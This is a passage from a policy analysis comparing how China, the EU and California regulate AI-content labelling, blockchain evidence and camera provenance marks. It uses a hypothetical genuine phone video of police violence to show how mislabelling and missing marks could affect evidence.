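Under Article 17, if a party gives reasonable grounds for thinking the data changed after storage, the court considers whether the platform follows government rules and technical standards, and whether a party has an interest in the platform and used technology to interfere with the evidence. Article 18 covers claims that data was false before storage. The court must review such a claim if the objecting party offers evidence or grounds, and may then require the proponent to prove where the data came from and how it was made. If the proponent cannot do so and no other evidence supports the data, the court must not accept it as authentic.

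If the lawyer for the man suing the police officer had stored the phone video on a blockchain the day she received it, the presumption would protect the file from that day on. The officer could still argue that the video was fake when she received it, and the man might then have to prove its origin without knowing who filmed it. Police footage stored at the moment of recording would leave a much shorter period to argue about.

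Private companies such as Baoquan run some of the storage platforms, and the courts run others. According to *Evidentiary value and evidentiary status of blockchain evidence*, a journal article, the three internet courts have launched "judicial alliance" blockchains. A judge may therefore have to assess a system run by their own court. This matters little in a copyright dispute between two companies but could matter more when a citizen sues a public body, which the 2021 rules also cover. Under Article 17, the judge considers whether the parties have an interest in the platform, but not whether the court or the state does. Article 19 gives some protection by allowing the parties to ask for an expert and the court to have another institution examine the data.

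### China's three levels of AI label

China's labelling rules for AI content, the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English copy archived by AGORA), took effect on 1 September 2025. They set out two kinds of label. Visible labels are words, sounds or symbols that people can notice. Hidden labels are stored in the file's metadata and contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

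Social media services and other platforms must check uploaded files and label them at one of three levels:

- If the metadata clearly identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is.
- If the metadata has no such label but the uploader says the file is AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be.
- If neither applies but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of AI, the platform must say that it suspects the file is AI-generated.

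The levels give viewers more information than a single "AI" label would. But metadata is usually easy to edit, and someone could plant a hidden label in a genuine recording to put it at the most certain level. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, regulators published a mandatory standard and encoding rules alongside the Measures. Companies need these to read each other's labels, but a forger could presumably use them too.

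The "suspected" level is the greater danger for the phone video, because the platform relies on its own judgement and could mistake compression or poor light for a trace of AI. The platform must also add information about the content to the file's metadata, so a mistake might carry over to other sites with the clip.

Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels, or to harm others through improper labelling. The Measures set no procedure or deadline for correcting a mistake. Public security departments, which include the police, are among the regulators that deal with violations. The Measures do not expressly let them order a label on a particular clip, but a platform that fears punishment for missing a fake may decide it is safer to label a clip of police violence as suspected AI.

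Under one provision, an AI service may give a user content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the service has explained the user's duties. The service must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Those logs might later help a court by showing that a fake came from that service, if someone requested them in time.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect the marks. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

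The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons need not label them, even if they post them on social media, but the AI tool must still mark them. Companies and professional users do not have to mark or label deepfakes made before August.

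The Act exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the content. The guidelines give sharpening, noise reduction and blurring faces as examples, but removing an object requires a mark if it changes the content's meaning. Erasing a litter bin from the phone video would probably not require one, which could prevent the reversal attack described earlier. But the guidelines do not stop a cautious company from marking every edit. The sharpening exemption is also risky, because a tool like the one in *Puloka* can invent detail while appearing only to improve clarity.

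Another exemption covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. Police using such a system could lawfully produce synthetic content with no AI mark. A missing mark is therefore weaker evidence that a file is genuine when the file comes from the police than when it comes from an ordinary user of a tool that marks its output.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 June 2026 (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Signatories use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas (*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). A company that does not sign must show regulators that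 its own methods work. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duties under Article 50, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce serious risks to society, and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so. It sets no standard for the labels' accuracy.

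### How platforms label AI content

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. The researchers collected 10,722 public posts by searching for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war" and "flood", and five linked to AI. Three of them examined 500 of the posts and judged 75 to be deepfakes as EU law defines them. Of these, 43 came from the searches about public risks, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43 (33 per cent). The deepfakes with available viewing figures had a median of 160,000 views.

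They also made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them from new accounts. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals that free tools could find. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads:

| Platform | AI-made uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |

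The researchers then downloaded the posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. A viewer who saved an unlabelled fake and reposted it elsewhere would often have passed on less evidence of its origin than the AI tool had supplied.

The samples are small and come from one period, and the researchers warn against treating the results as rates for whole platforms. They counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The audit also took place before the grace period for older AI systems ended, and labelling may have improved since.

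For the man with the phone video, the most important gap is that the researchers uploaded only AI-made files, so the test could not show how often platforms label genuine recordings as AI. In the annotated sample, platforms had labelled five posts as AI even though the researchers found no clear signs of it after spending a long time on each. The labels may have been correct, based on signals that people cannot see, or some of the posts may have been real.

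YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain guesses, although it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. The sender of the phone video could not remove a label based on a planted mark that YouTube treated as reliable.

The audit also shows that a missing AI label is weak evidence that a post is genuine. If platforms label 33 per cent of deepfakes and no genuine posts, 67 per cent of deepfakes have no label. A missing label then multiplies the odds that a post is genuine by about 1.5 (1 divided by 0.67). If a video already had an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, a missing label would raise that chance to about 86 per cent.

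### California's rules for AI companies, platforms and cameras

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and expanded it with AB 853 in 2025. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) contains both texts. The duties begin in stages:

| Who must act | From | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies whose systems have over a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool |
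| Platforms with over two million monthly users | 1 January 2027 | Look for standard provenance data, show users what it reveals, and not knowingly remove it where avoiding this is feasible |
| Sites that offer AI systems for download | 1 January 2027 | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | 1 January 2028, for devices first produced for sale from that date | Give users the option of a hidden mark, and add it by default |

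The hidden mark in AI content must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time the content was made, as far as that is feasible and reasonable. A camera's mark must give the camera's maker and model and the time of recording. The camera rules apply only where technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. A Content Credential could probably meet these requirements.

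The detection tool reports whether that company's own system created or altered a file. To check the phone video, the lawyer might have to try several companies' tools, and negative results would not rule out a fake made with a system the Act does not cover. The tool must accept files and web links, and the company may not keep a submitted file longer than necessary.

Platforms will have to report the provenance data they find, but AB 853, unlike China's rules, does not require them to guess whether an unmarked file is synthetic. The ban on removing data covers social media, file-sharing sites, and messaging services that let users send content to more than 100 people at once. The app that carried the phone video might fall outside the ban if it allowed only smaller groups.

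Each violation of the California Act carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), only public authorities can enforce the Act. A person whose recording receives a misleading label therefore cannot sue under it.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the state Senate passed a rewrite of the Act by 33 votes to 1. The bill would drop the visible-label option and the threshold of a million users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that it would also replace the detection tool with one that verifies disclosures, and let companies use suitable third-party tools. The bill was still pending when the Act took effect in August.

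### Five questions for the three systems

The phone video could pass through any of these systems, so it is useful to compare how each would affect someone with a genuine recording that a powerful opponent wants to discredit.

| Question | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that content is AI-made? | The AI service, the uploader or the platform, which must label suspected AI | The AI company and professional users. Platforms also apply their own policies | The AI company. Platforms will report the marks they find |
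| Can a person contest a wrong label? | The Measures ban harmful labelling but set no appeal procedure | Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken Article 50 can complain to a regulator | Users can give feedback on a company's detection tool but cannot sue under the Act |
| Does any rule bar treating a missing mark as proof of fakery? | No | No | No |
| Who can audit the checking tool? | Regulators receive labelling documents. Courts can order checks of blockchain data | Regulators can ask for access, and people exposed to the content can use the detector | Anyone can test the free tool, but the Act requires no independent inspection |
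| Can a witness stay anonymous? | Not when using the courts' online platform, which requires a real name | Marks should not involve information about the creator, according to the Commission | Detection tools may not show personal data, but data in a digital signature falls outside this protection |

Regulators are of limited help to someone who needs a label corrected quickly. The EU's complaint process concerns whether a company has met its duties under Article 50. A platform that mislabels a clip under its own policy may not have broken that article, which does not apply to platforms that merely distribute content. In California, a public lawyer would have to decide that the case was worth bringing. Many viewers would probably have dismissed the video before a regulator reached a conclusion.

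The Commission's guidelines come closest to limiting what people infer from marks. Under them, people who assess illegal content should not let an AI label influence the decision. This principle is useful, but it covers whether labelled content is lawful, not whether unlabelled content is genuine. The Hangzhou court's refusal to raise or lower the standard for blockchain evidence likewise concerned only evidence that had a blockchain record. None of the three systems makes a missing mark proof of fakery either, so judges and viewers remain free to draw their own conclusions about unmarked content.

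California gives outsiders the most direct way to audit detection tools. The tools must work through an interface for other software, so a researcher could submit thousands of genuine videos and count the false alarms. But the Act lets companies set reasonable limits on access to protect their systems, and heavy testing might lead them to do so. The EU guidelines favour detectors that follow public standards and run on a person's own device, which would let a journalist check a sensitive recording without sending it to the tool's maker.

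Anonymity depends on more than the mark itself. The European guidance protects it most clearly, but the guidance is not binding and concerns AI marks, so it would not necessarily govern a phone that signed genuine footage. California's camera mark need not name the owner, but AB 853 removed information within a digital signature from the state's definition of personal provenance data, so a signature could still identify the person filming. In China, the real-name requirement would apply to the lawyer who submitted the video online, not to the person who sent it to her. The sender would still face China's other identification rules and might have to come forward to prove where the clip came from.

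### The case for mandates, and the danger

A voluntary mark does little if most AI companies leave it out or most platforms remove it. In its analysis of AB 853, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the aim as "a regime in which all content can be verified". The European audit supports part of this argument, because the AI tools had marked most of the test files and the platforms still missed many of them.

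Wider marking of AI content could help the man with the phone video even though his clip has no mark. If platforms labelled 90 per cent of fakes and no genuine recordings, a missing AI label would multiply the odds that a clip was genuine by 10, compared with about 1.5 at the rate in the audit. The benefit would be much smaller for recordings that reach court, because someone who fabricates evidence has a strong reason to remove the marks or use software that never adds them. It would also shrink if platforms often labelled genuine footage as AI.

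Marks on genuine recordings have the opposite effect and make his unmarked clip more suspect, as the earlier calculation of missing credentials showed. Another analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly's *AB 853* (2025), describes a future in which content can be classified at scale as "either authentic or artificial". A clip without a camera mark or an AI mark fits neither category, and a viewer who expects one of the two may assume it is artificial.

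California's camera rule will not affect older devices, which many people will keep using for years. New phones must let their owners turn the mark off, but they will add it by default, so most people will probably leave it on. The ban on stripping marks protects people who sign their footage, but it could make things harder for those who turn the mark off, because it weakens the most common innocent explanation for a missing credential, which is that an app removed it.
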